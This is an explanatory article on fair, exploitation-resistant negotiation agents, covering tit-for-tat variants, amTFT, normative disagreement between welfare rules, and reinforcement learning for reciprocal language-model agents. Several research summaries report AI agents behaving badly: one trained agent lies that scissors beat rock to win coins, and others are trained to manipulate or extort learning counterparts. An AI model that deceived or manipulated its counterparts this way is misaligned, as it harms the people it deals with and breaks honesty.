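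Nice Tit for Tat came seventh of the eight finalists, with an average score of 0.678, though the agents in fourth to seventh place were statistically indistinguishable. HardHeaded won with 0.749, and Gahboninho came second with 0.740. These figures come from Baarslag and colleagues, who repeated the final 30 times afterwards. They also had each agent negotiate with a copy of itself, but did not count those negotiations towards the ranking.

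| Counterpart | Nice Tit for Tat's score | Counterpart's score | HardHeaded's score against the same counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.576 |
| Gahboninho | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.706 |
| Agent K | 0.683 | 0.793 | 0.732 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.836 | 0.718 | 0.913 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.764 |

IAMhaggler2011 was the finalist that conceded most readily. Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.836 against it, compared with HardHeaded's 0.913. Its designers likewise say that Nice Tit for Tat did not rank at the top because it does not exploit conceding counterparts enough. A fair-minded principal might accept the lower score because the other side did better, with IAMhaggler2011 scoring 0.718 against Nice Tit for Tat and only 0.611 against HardHeaded.

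Against HardHeaded, a tough agent, Nice Tit for Tat scores 0.642, while a second HardHeaded scores 0.576. In the scenario with the most possible deals, two copies of HardHeaded never reached an agreement. But Nice Tit for Tat can be exploited, since HardHeaded scores 0.764 against it and another Nice Tit for Tat scores only 0.634. If principals could choose only between these two programs and copied whichever earned more, about two-thirds would end up using HardHeaded.

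Gahboninho makes a few small concessions at the start to find out whether the counterpart responds, and if so, it concedes almost nothing afterwards. Nice Tit for Tat finished almost level with Gahboninho and scored better against it than any other finalist did, even though this strategy looks ideal for exploiting an agent that matches concessions. Baarslag and colleagues also simulated tournaments in which eight entrants could switch to any finalist's program. The only line-up in which nobody gained by switching had seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit for Tat. Switching led to this line-up from 37 percent of the possible starting line-ups and continued in an endless cycle from the rest.

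### Did it really match its counterparts?

In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) gave each program a concession rate between 0 and 1. A program that never moves from its own favourite deal has a rate of 0, and one that offers the counterpart's favourite has a rate of 1. In the bicycle sale, a buyer's agent that goes from $60 to $80 has a rate of 0.5. They ran each program against a Hardliner, which repeats its own favourite deal until the deadline, and a Conceder, which lowers its demands steadily from the start.

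They called a program a matcher if it concedes to the Conceder and holds firm against the Hardliner, and an inverter if it does the opposite. Of 13 programs, only a simple version of tit-for-tat was a matcher. It conceded at a rate of 0.42 against the Conceder and 0.01 against the Hardliner. The Nice Tit for Tat paper cites this analysis when it describes its agent as playing tough against hardheaded negotiators.

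The agent that competed behaved differently. When Baarslag and colleagues repeated the measurement with the 2011 finalists, Nice Tit for Tat had a concession rate of 0.169 against the Conceder and 0.876 against the Hardliner, which makes it look like an inverter. In the bicycle sale, a rate of 0.876 would mean offering about $95 to a seller who never lowered the price.

The low concession rate against the Conceder is easier to defend than the high one against the Hardliner, because most of the scenarios had deals that were very good for both sides. An agent could therefore concede all the way to the Nash point without giving up much. In one scenario about buying a car, a deal worth about 0.93 to each side would have required a concession rate below 0.1. The rate of 0.876 against the Hardliner is far beyond the Nash point in most of these scenarios.

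Two features of the competition version help to explain this. The agent makes larger concessions when time is running out, and it never retaliates. If the counterpart's new offer is worse than the last, the agent treats the change as a mistake and waits for a better one. This keeps a misunderstanding from escalating, but it also lets a counterpart withdraw a concession without penalty.

### Two cautious agents

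Two agents that strictly match concessions can stall at the start. If a seller's agent asking $100 and a buyer's agent offering $60 each wait for the other to concede, neither will move before the deadline. Nice Tit for Tat scored 0.634 against itself, lower than its average against the other finalists. Two copies of it earned a combined 1.268, less than the 1.406 that Nice Tit for Tat and HardHeaded earned together. These averages combine impasses, late deals and inefficient deals, so stalling is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

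NegMAS's *KindConcessionRecommender* deals with the problem by making one small concession first and matching the counterpart's concessions after that. It also has a setting called kindness, which is the fraction of the range that the agent concedes every round, whatever the counterpart does. With kindness at 0.05, an agent buying the bicycle raises its offer by $2 per round unprompted. Two such agents soon agree on a price, but a seller who never moves from $92 only has to wait 16 rounds for the buyer's agent to reach her price. A separate setting makes the agent raise its demands when the counterpart retreats, which Nice Tit for Tat does not do, but neither setting penalises a seller for standing still.

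### A later agent that came first

A decade later, *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?* (Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues, 2021) presented an agent that also aims for the Nash point and reciprocates concessions, but more cautiously. It groups the counterpart's offers into batches of 25 and finds the median value of the fifth it likes best in each batch. If this median is higher than in every earlier batch, the agent lowers its own target by the difference, but by at most 0.03 at a time. A single generous offer among many poor ones therefore has little effect, and a sudden large concession cannot draw an equally large one in return. If a batch is worse than the best earlier one, the published algorithm raises the target again.

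They also changed how the agent learns preferences. It counts how often each option appears in the counterpart's offers, assuming that people and programs ask most often for what they value most. A stubborn counterpart that keeps repeating one offer distorts the count, because every option in that offer starts to look essential. The agent therefore gives each repetition less weight than the last. It starts aiming for the Nash point only after the counterpart has offered at least 5 percent of all possible deals. If the counterpart reveals too little, the agent eventually stops using its model of the counterpart's preferences and proposes deals that resemble the best offer it has received.

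The researchers tested Nice Tit for Tat against seven earlier agents, including HardHeaded and Gahboninho, in six scenarios. Each pair negotiated 120 times, and each agent also negotiated against itself.

| Agent | Average score | Average distance from the Nash point | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues' agent | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0% |
| CUHK Agent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 4.68% |
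| Gahboninho | 0.78 | 0.21 | 5.52% |
| HardHeaded | 0.76 | 0.22 | 8.33% |
| TheNegotiatorReloaded | 0.75 | 0.27 | 12.5% |

The agent got the highest score and reached the fairest deals. The competitive agents lost much of their advantage through impasses. TheNegotiatorReloaded, for instance, failed to reach agreement in more than a quarter of its negotiations with itself.

This is the best evidence so far that a principal can have a fair agent without accepting worse deals, though the test conditions favored the agent. The researchers left out scenarios in which deals lose value over time, so the agent lost nothing by waiting. They also chose the batch size using three of the six scenarios and four of the seven opponents, but the agent's own score was 0.80 with every size they tried.

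The new agent is less exploitable than Nice Tit for Tat was. A counterpart facing it scores 0.79 by using the same agent and 0.82 by using HardHeaded. Switching to HardHeaded therefore gains 0.03, compared with 0.13 against Nice Tit for Tat. In one of the stable mixtures that Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues calculated, 72 percent of players use their agent and 28 percent use HardHeaded. The scenarios differ from those of 2011, so this mixture is only roughly comparable to a market that is two-thirds HardHeaded.

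However, the agent's perfect record of agreements depends on a rule that stubborn counterparts can exploit. In the last thousandth of the available time, the agent accepts any offer at least as good as the best it has received. A seller who held out for $92 until then would get $92. The agent did well despite this rule because few of its opponents were that stubborn. HardHeaded, for example, concedes near the end and uses its own model to look for deals the counterpart will like.

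### Bargaining with people

Programs can exchange thousands of offers in a few minutes, which gives a learning agent plenty of data, but people make far fewer offers. Jonker and Aydoğan (2021), in *Deniz*, cite experts who say that negotiations usually last from about 3 rounds in the United States to about 20 in North Africa. Their agent, Deniz, advises human negotiators on what to offer. It follows a schedule of concessions based on the expected number of rounds and adds a tit-for-tat rule to prevent exploitation. If the counterpart cooperates and then makes a selfish move, Deniz holds its position.

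Unlike the agents that give in at the deadline, Deniz stops conceding when the expected rounds run out and may end the talks. It reached no deal against a hardheaded agent. Its rule also has a gap because it counts a repeated offer as cooperative. Until the rounds run out, it keeps conceding to a seller who repeats an offer of $92, but not to one who raises the price from $90 to $92.

In another test, the designers played a reasonable counterpart that opened close to the Nash point and waited for Deniz to concede. Their first offers were worth about 0.70 to them, and the one Deniz accepted in the tenth round was worth 0.58. Deniz opens with its own favourite deal and concedes on a schedule, so a counterpart that starts with a fair offer has to wait and may give up more in the meantime. Against people who had never seen it, Deniz earned significantly more than they did. In their own tests,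 the designers had given Deniz the counterpart's true preferences, which no agent would have when bargaining with a stranger.

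## Learned reciprocity and disagreement about what is fair

Nice Tit for Tat and its successors judge a counterpart by its offers, but many dealings provide no such clear signal. A supplier can cooperate or cheat through hundreds of small choices about quality and timing, none of which is obviously cooperation or cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that first learns what cooperation looks like and then applies the logic of tit-for-tat, a method they call approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

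### Counting what a deviation gained

In Coins, one of their test games, two players move around a grid of 25 squares on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Together they do best if each collects only its own colour, but each has an incentive to take every coin.

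The agent prepares by training against a copy of itself in two separate runs of reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In one run, each copy is rewarded for its own points, and both learn to grab every coin. This behavior becomes the punishing policy. In the other, each is rewarded for the combined score, and both learn to leave the other's coins alone, which becomes the cooperative policy.

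In a real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the counterpart departs from that policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations begin with the move the counterpart actually made and half with the cooperative one. The difference in the counterpart's average score between the two halves is its gain from deviating, and the agent adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishing policy for long enough for the counterpart to lose more than it gained. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

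Suppose a shop buys one bicycle a month from the same seller, with the usual limits of $60 and $100. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in trade, punishment can simply mean no longer dealing with the other side, which here costs the seller $20 a month. Suppose also that the shop punishes her once she has overcharged it by more than $15 in total, and that each punishment must cost her at least one and a half times what she gained. If she charges $92 instead of $80 once, the total is $12 and the shop keeps buying. If she does it again, the total reaches $24 and the punishment must cost her at least $36, so the shop stops buying for two months. She loses $40 and ends up $16 worse off than if she had charged $80 throughout. The shop also loses $40, on top of the $24 it overpaid.

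The results in Coins show whether the threat works. The last two columns give the counterpart's score.

| Agent | Its score against a copy of itself | Its score against an agent that takes every coin | Counterpart's score if it always cooperates | Counterpart's score if it takes every coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Takes every coin | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

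A counterpart scores twice as much by cooperating with amTFT as by taking every coin, whereas it scores most against an agent that always cooperates by taking every coin. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new, selfish agent against a fixed amTFT agent, it learned to cooperate, and both scored higher than two selfish agents do against each other. But amTFT still loses 14 points to a counterpart that never starts cooperating, because it goes back to cooperating after every punishment. They suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

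They also prove that cooperating is the best reply to amTFT if the counterpart would lose more from a long enough punishment than it could gain from any single deviation. As with ordinary tit-for-tat, this requires the counterpart to care about the future.

### False accusations

The running total tracks gains rather than moves because there are usually many ways to cooperate. A player can take a different route around the grid and still collect only its own coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version of grim trigger, a rule that permanently stops cooperating after one defection. This version counted any unexpected move as a defection, and it scored only 2 against a copy of itself, no better than agents that take every coin.

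An agent that measures gains has to estimate them, and its errors can lead it to reject an honest seller. Suppose the seller's costs vary, and the shop's agent misjudges the fair price by $4 each month, too high or too low with equal probability. The errors cancel out on average, but the running total can still grow large, and the agent stops buying once it passes $15. Even if the seller always charges the true fair price, there is a 27 percent chance that the agent does so within a year and a 42 percent chance within two.

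Doubling the threshold to $30 cuts the one-year risk of a false accusation to about 2 percent, but it also lets the seller charge $92 twice before the agent responds. Harsher punishments deter more cheating but make each false accusation more harmful. A consistent error is worse than a random one because it adds up. With the original $15 threshold, an agent that overestimates the seller's gain by just $1 every month will accuse her in the sixteenth month.

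Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) had this problem when they reused the method in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Long simulations made the estimates so noisy that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They switched to comparing only the immediate rewards of the actual and the cooperative move, which is less noisy but misses later gains.

### Two fair rules that clash

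A second kind of false accusation can occur even when every estimate is correct. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed there is only one way to divide the gains from cooperation and left open how to choose among several. Stastny and colleagues took up that question for agents whose principals train them separately, as two companies would, and then let them meet.

Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Suppose the buyer and seller of a bicycle have agreed on the price but not on where to hand it over. If the buyer collects it from the seller's home, the seller gains $40 and the buyer gains $10. If they meet halfway, each gains $20. If they insist on different places, there is no sale.

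A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome by combining what each side gets. Three well-known ones give three different answers here.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Choice | Seller's and buyer's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the gains | Her home | $40, $10 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of the two gains | Halfway | $20, $20 |
| Nash | The product of the gains | A coin toss between the two | $30, $15 on average |

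All three are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the two sides swap places. This rules out some demands. If the only possible deals gave the two sides either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would prefer the second deal, so an agent that insisted on it would simply be tough. But a seller's agent that insists on meeting at her home and a buyer's agent that insists on meeting halfway can both justify their positions. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of conflict normative disagreement.

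The price of a bicycle alone does not cause this problem, because it only divides the $40. The utilitarian rule has no preference among prices, and the other two rules both choose $80. A payment can also settle the dispute over the handover. If the buyer comes to the seller's home and the seller pays him $15 for his trouble, each gains $25, which is better for both than meeting halfway. This works only if each side knows what the other gains and they can exchange money.

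Language models sometimes overlook such solutions. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents built on three models negotiated over shared resources that they needed for different projects. In 12.5 percent of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount, and almost half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have achieved together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9 percent of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7 percent. According to the study, the agents split equally because it is a socially acceptable shortcut that lets them avoid finding out what each one needs.

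### Self-play and cross-play

To measure the damage, Stastny and colleagues compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs meet. Two of their games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, have one obvious form of cooperation. The other two, the repeated B-or-S game and a new version of Coins, have several. In the new version of Coins, the players can take some coins only by acting together, which gives the largest total payoff but favours one of them. Each player can also take certain coins alone, which lets the disadvantaged player catch up.

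Some agents used amTFT with either a utilitarian rule or an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty from the total payoff when one side gets more than the other. Others used LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its own behaviour changes what the other learns.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coins game, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the other two games, agents did slightly worse in cross-play with agents that had the same welfare function, and much worse with agents that had a different one. The LOLA agents had no explicit fairness rule, but in the B-or-S game, separate training runs still settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Two principals can therefore end up with incompatible agents even if neither chose a position on fairness.

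In the new Coins game, an amTFT agent sometimes classified the other agent's moves as defection and punished them, even though those moves followed an impartial rule. A fair-minded buyer whose agent made this mistake would lose deals with equally fair-minded sellers.

### Agents that accept several rules

The researchers' remedy is an agent that holds a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function and picks again from the set if the counterpart seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that looks like real defection. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

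The table below shows the results for the new Coins game. A score of 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the two rules, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

| Rules one player accepts | Other player accepts utilitarian only | Other player accepts inequity-averse only | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
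| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing, a utilitarian agent with an inequity-averse one, scored 0.12. Making the utilitarian agent flexible raises the score to 0.91, and making the inequity-averse agent flexible raises it to 0.69. When the two players swap rules, the pairing scores 0.92, probably because the rules clash only when each player's rule favours that player. If the player who benefits more from the shared coins is also the one averse to inequality, neither player demands more for itself.

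However, flexibility has a drawback. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent willing to follow either rule will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever its counterpart accepts nothing else. The table below shows the effect on the principals in the handover example, with the seller's gain listed first. Two flexible agents end up at each place half the time.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent insists on halfway | Buyer's agent accepts either place |
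|---|---|---|
| Insists on her home | $0, $0 | $40, $10 |
| Accepts either place | $20, $20 | $30, $15 |

Against a flexible agent, the seller gains $10 by having her own agent insist, and the buyer gains $5. If both agents insist, neither principal gets anything. Suppose neither principal can see the other's choice, and each chooses to insist just often enough that the other does equally well by insisting or being flexible. Each then insists a third of the time, and one sale in nine fails. The seller averages $26.67 and the buyer $13.33, less than they would get if both agents were flexible.

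Better programming cannot remove this trade-off. An agreement to meet halfway is stable only if the seller cannot gain by insisting on her home, so a buyer's agent that upholds the agreement must limit a seller who insists to at most $20. Likewise, a seller's agent that upholds meeting at her home must limit a buyer who insists on halfway to at most $10. When these two agents meet, the seller therefore gets at most $20 and the buyer at most $10, and they may get much less. An agent that does better than this against people with other ideas of fairness gives those people a reason to hold out.

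If the flexible agent accepts only impartial rules, though, its loss is limited, because a counterpart can at most hold it to the least favourable of them. The seller would then get $20, half of what her own rule would give her but better than no sale. An agent can also take a middle course and leave a counterpart somewhat worse off for insisting on a different idea of fairness, without refusing all cooperation.

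Bargaining was easier in these experiments than it would be in reality, since each agent knew exactly what the other was trying to achieve. Without that knowledge, an agent might be unable to tell whether its counterpart was following a different fairness rule or just being greedy. A tough seller could also claim to be a utilitarian whenever that suited her.

### Degrees of cooperation

Both versions of amTFT either cooperate fully or punish. Tobias Baumann's University College London thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proposes a gradual tit-for-tat that matches how cooperative the counterpart is. The agent maximises its own gain plus the counterpart's gain multiplied by a weight between 0 (pure selfishness) and 1 (full cooperation). It estimates the counterpart's weight and adopts it as its own.

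The agent can estimate how much weight its counterpart gives to the other side's gains by observing the counterpart's actions. Suppose a buyer's agent thinks the seller's weight is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The seller includes a lock that costs her $5 and is worth $15 to the buyer, which she would do only if her weight were above 1/3. This rules out 0 and raises the average estimate to 0.75. She then declines to deliver the bicycle, which would have cost her $10 and been worth $15 to the buyer. A seller with a weight of 1 would have delivered it, so her weight must be 0.5. The buyer's agent then gives her gains the same weight, doing her a favour only if it is worth more than twice as much to her as it costs the buyer. Alternatively, the agent can estimate the weight from its own earnings, which should be higher when the counterpart is more cooperative.

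Baumann suggests setting the agent's own weight slightly above its estimate of the other agent's weight. Without that allowance, small misjudgements can build up. If two agents start with weights of 1 and each estimates the other's weight at 90 percent of its true value, both weights fall to 0.35 after ten rounds. Adding 0.05 to each estimate keeps the weights from falling below 0.5.

This version gives little guidance on the price, because any discount is zero-sum, so a seller with any weight below 1 still asks for as much as she can get. Baumann allows for other welfare functions, such as the Nash product, but assumes the two sides already agree on which one is fair. Gradual tit-for-tat therefore does not solve the problem Stastny and colleagues identified, and Baumann left experiments with it to future work.

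### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of reciprocity, but they do not always reciprocate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' choices in a repeated dilemma depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Four models were more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, while Qwen was less likely to.

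Ordinary reinforcement learning makes matters worse. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models to maximise their own rewards in three repeated games, and all became greedy. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first who values them more. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Honest players who always give the coins to whoever values them more each average 50 points a round, while two players who both demand everything each average 27.5. The greedy models told the truth about how much they valued the coins but demanded all of them anyway.

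Piche and colleagues then used a method called advantage alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. A move's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a high advantage for the agent. Advantage alignment adds a second term, which multiplies how well the agent has done recently by how much the current move helps the counterpart. This term reinforces moves that help the counterpart when the agent has been doing well, and moves that hurt the counterpart when it has been doing badly. Training requires access to both sides' rewards, but the finished agent does not.

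The researchers applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, and tested the resulting agents against greedy and unconditionally cooperative ones. In the split game shown in the table, the two sides exchange no messages, and each knows what the items are worth to the other.

| Pairing (first agent's score listed first) | Split game without messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
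| Reciprocal and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Reciprocal and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The reciprocal agents resist exploitation well. In the split game, a counterpart facing a reciprocal agent earns 86.5 with a greedy agent and 109.8 with another reciprocal agent. The principal gives up almost nothing for this protection, since a reciprocal agent scores 82.0 against a greedy counterpart and a greedy agent would score 82.5.

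In a harder test, Piche and colleagues trained new agents, each to beat a fixed opponent. The agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, learned to cheat. The rules of rock-paper-scissors decided which player valued the coins more, and the agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. The agent trained against the reciprocal agent learned to cooperate. Instructing an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games.

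The last row of the table is less reassuring for a principal who wants to be fair, because the reciprocal agent took advantage of a counterpart that never retaliated. The agent earned 134, while the unconditional cooperator earned 102.7. The vengeful players in Huck and Oechssler's model had the same flaw. Training taught the agent to be firm with greedy counterparts and to cooperate with those that could retaliate, but not to be fair to those that never did.

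The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. The games also don't test disagreement about what is fair. Each player is equally likely to be the one who values the coins more, so giving them to that player produces both the largest total and, over many rounds, an equal split. Nobody yet knows how two reciprocal language models would behave if one favoured the largest total and the other an equal split.

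An agent does not need reciprocity to resist exploitation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model only to capture as much of the surplus as possible. The model captured more than twice the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4, and it remained effective against hostile counterparts. Its principal would get good prices, but a fair seller would do no better against it than a tough seller would.

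The choice of reward can also make an agent less willing to refuse deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model less selective about which deals it accepted. The reward was zero both for rightly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than the agent's limit, so a buyer's agent with a limit of $100 got the same reward for paying $105 as for walking away. Similarly, if the reward counts only dollars, training on single sales will teach an agent to accept $92, even when its principal would rather refuse.

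### Agents that keep adapting

Piche and colleagues' reciprocal agent stopped learning before it met its opponents. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) showed in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that agents are easier to manipulate if they keep learning from their negotiations. They paired two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One updated itself after every 20 rounds to increase its own reward. The other, called the shaper, updated only after seeing several of those updates, so it could learn how its behaviour changed its partner.

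Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point per round each. The shaper earned 3.96 per round, while its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then gradually stopped while its partner kept cooperating. A seller could try the same with an agent that learns from past sales, by offering good prices until the agent has learned to trust her and then slowly raising them.

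The same technique can produce cooperation. In a game where both players do best by coordinating but risk a loss if only one tries, a shaper raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. It also produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after the researchers changed its reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward.

Adapting within a single negotiation carries a similar risk. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the prisoner's dilemma against a wide variety of opponents. The models learned to identify their opponent and adapt to it within a 100-round game. A second agent, trained only against one of these models, learned to extort it by rewarding it just enough that unequal cooperation was still its best reply. As with the flexible agent, the side that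 adapts ends up accepting the terms of the side that does not.

However, when two extorting agents trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also learned to cooperate. The variety was essential, because agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting. Agents also ended up defecting if the researchers told them at the start of each game which opponent they were facing.

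## Refusing unfair offers just often enough that they do not pay

An agent that accepts several fairness rules can make some deals that would otherwise fail, but a counterpart can gain by insisting on whichever rule suits it best. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to keep those deals without rewarding that tactic. Under his rule, an agent may accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own.

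### Four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In Yudkowsky's example, two programs that have access to each other's source code play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Four rounds of mutual cooperation give total scores of (12, 12), and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

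Suppose the second program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the first cooperates in all four. The result would be (9, 14). If the first program considers only this choice, it will accept, because 9 is more than the 8 it would get by refusing. But then any program that can read its code will offer it this bargain and never (12, 12). Yudkowsky therefore thinks the first program should refuse.

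Honest disagreement is harder to handle. Suppose the second program sincerely considers (11, 13) fair. Accepting that would reward programs for having self-serving ideas of fairness, while refusing would leave both with 8. Yudkowsky's rule allows something in between, such as (10, 11). The second program gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to equal shares. The first gets 10, less than the 11 it would have had by giving in. Neither has profited from its own idea of fairness, and both do better than with no agreement. (The numbers are only illustrative. In this game, if one side gets 11, the other can get at most 12.67.)

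### A list of worse and worse deals

To apply the rule, an agent lists deals, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for both sides, as in Yudkowsky's sequence (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list ends well before the deals become extremely lopsided, and beyond that point the agent prefers no deal. The counterpart makes its own list, and with luck the two agree on a deal somewhere between the ones they each consider fair.

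This cannot work when the two sides negotiate only the price of one bicycle, because whatever the buyer loses the seller gains, but it can work when they also negotiate the quantity. Suppose a shop wants ten bicycles, with the usual limits of $60 and $100 per bicycle. The shop considers $80 fair and the seller considers $88 fair. Each will move towards the other's price, but only for fewer bicycles.

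| Price | Most the shop will buy | Seller's gain from that number | Most the seller will sell | Shop's gain from that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 10 | $200 | 5 | $100 |
| $84 | 8 | $192 | 7 | $112 |
| $88 | 6 | $168 | 10 | $120 |

The best deal that both lists allow is seven bicycles at $84, which leaves three bicycles unsold and gives the seller $168 and the shop $112. The seller would have earned $200 by accepting the shop's price, and the shop would have earned $120 by accepting hers.

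### Armstrong's version without a penalty

In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should receive what the other thinks it deserves. The shop thinks the seller deserves $200, and the seller thinks the shop deserves $120. Trading eight bicycles at $85 gives them these amounts, so both do better than with seven at $84. Neither side can increase its gain by changing its claim, because each claim determines only what the other side gets.

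Other commenters saw a problem in that last feature. The seller gets $200 whether she calls $80, $88 or $96 fair, while the shop's gain falls from $200 to $120 to $40. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. Even a tiny penalty for unfair claims deters pirates, and a slightly larger one deters mildly spiteful agents. Armstrong's supporters replied that a penalty wastes value whenever two sides honestly disagree. Some commenters thought that agents that fully understood each other's decision-making would shrink their penalties towards zero and end up close to Armstrong's outcome.

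Another objection doesn't depend on spite. Suppose one shop in a hundred gives in and buys ten bicycles at $88. A seller who calls $88 fair earns $280 from that shop and still gets $200 from each of the others, so she has a reason to make the claim to everyone. Each of the other 99 shops loses $80 as a result. A $1 penalty would stop her here, but it would have to grow with the number of shops that give in. So Armstrong's version is better only where nobody can be exploited.

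Some waste may be unavoidable. According to the reference article *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky was responding to an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining method can always capture all the possible gains while giving the players no incentive to lie about their preferences.

### Accepting by chance

A buyer who wants only one bicycle can respond to an unfair price by sometimes refusing to buy, since he can't buy a smaller amount. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested accepting (11, 13) 80 percent of the time, so that the other program gets an average of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 points, the same as from equal shares. If the offer is accepted slightly less often, the other program gets less on average by making it than it would from equal shares.

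In the bicycle sale, the seller gains $20 at the fair price. If a higher price would give her a gain of *g* and the buyer accepts it with probability *p*, she expects *p* × *g*. The higher price does not pay if

*p* < 20/*g*

At $92, *g* is 32, so the buyer can accept with any probability below 0.625. At 0.6, the seller's expected gain is $19.20 and the buyer's is $4.80, whereas both get nothing if the buyer always refuses. The table shows one possible rule, under which the seller's expected gain falls slightly with each increase in price.

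| Price | Seller's gain if sold | Acceptance must be below | Buyer accepts with probability | Seller expects | Buyer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $20 | n/a | 1 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $84 | $24 | 0.833 | 0.82 | $19.68 | $13.12 |
| $88 | $28 | 0.714 | 0.70 | $19.60 | $8.40 |
| $92 | $32 | 0.625 | 0.60 | $19.20 | $4.80 |
| $96 | $36 | 0.556 | 0.52 | $18.72 | $2.08 |

A seller can use the same method against a buyer who insists on paying $68, by agreeing with a probability below 0.625.

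Random refusal does less harm than flat refusal when a buyer mistakes a fair offer for an unfair one. The seller whose minimum is really $84, and who asks for an equal split at $92, now makes the sale six times in ten. Random refusal also costs buyers less when some sellers never adjust. In the earlier market with one stubborn seller in twenty, random refusers would average $19.24, compared with $19.00 for flat refusers and $19.40 for accepters.

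However, the rule suits a buyer who wants money and does not want to be exploited, which is different from preferring fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, buying at $92 gives a buyer with α = 0.5 a utility of −4, so an agent that accepts that price 60 percent of the time makes him worse off than one that always refuses. His agent should use the random rule only up to $90, the highest price at which buying is no worse for him than going without.

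### When some buyers always accept

The probabilities in the table assume that the seller knows the buyer follows the rule. If she cannot tell, asking $92 earns her more than asking $80 once more than one buyer in sixteen accepts everything, because she earns $32 from each of those buyers and an average of $19.20 from the rest. Random refusers who accept 60 percent of the time therefore have to make up about 94 percent of the market to deter her, compared with three-eighths for flat refusers.

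*Ultimatum Game* makes the same point with a $10 stake and calls the accepting players "doves". The remedy is for the other players to refuse more often than the basic rule requires. If a quarter of buyers always accept $92, the others can accept it at most half the time. If half of buyers always accept it, the others can accept it at most a quarter of the time.

This may help explain why people are so harsh. The article reports how often people accepted each offer out of $10, including a group who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose intuitive answers are wrong. The proposer's expected earnings can be calculated from these rates.

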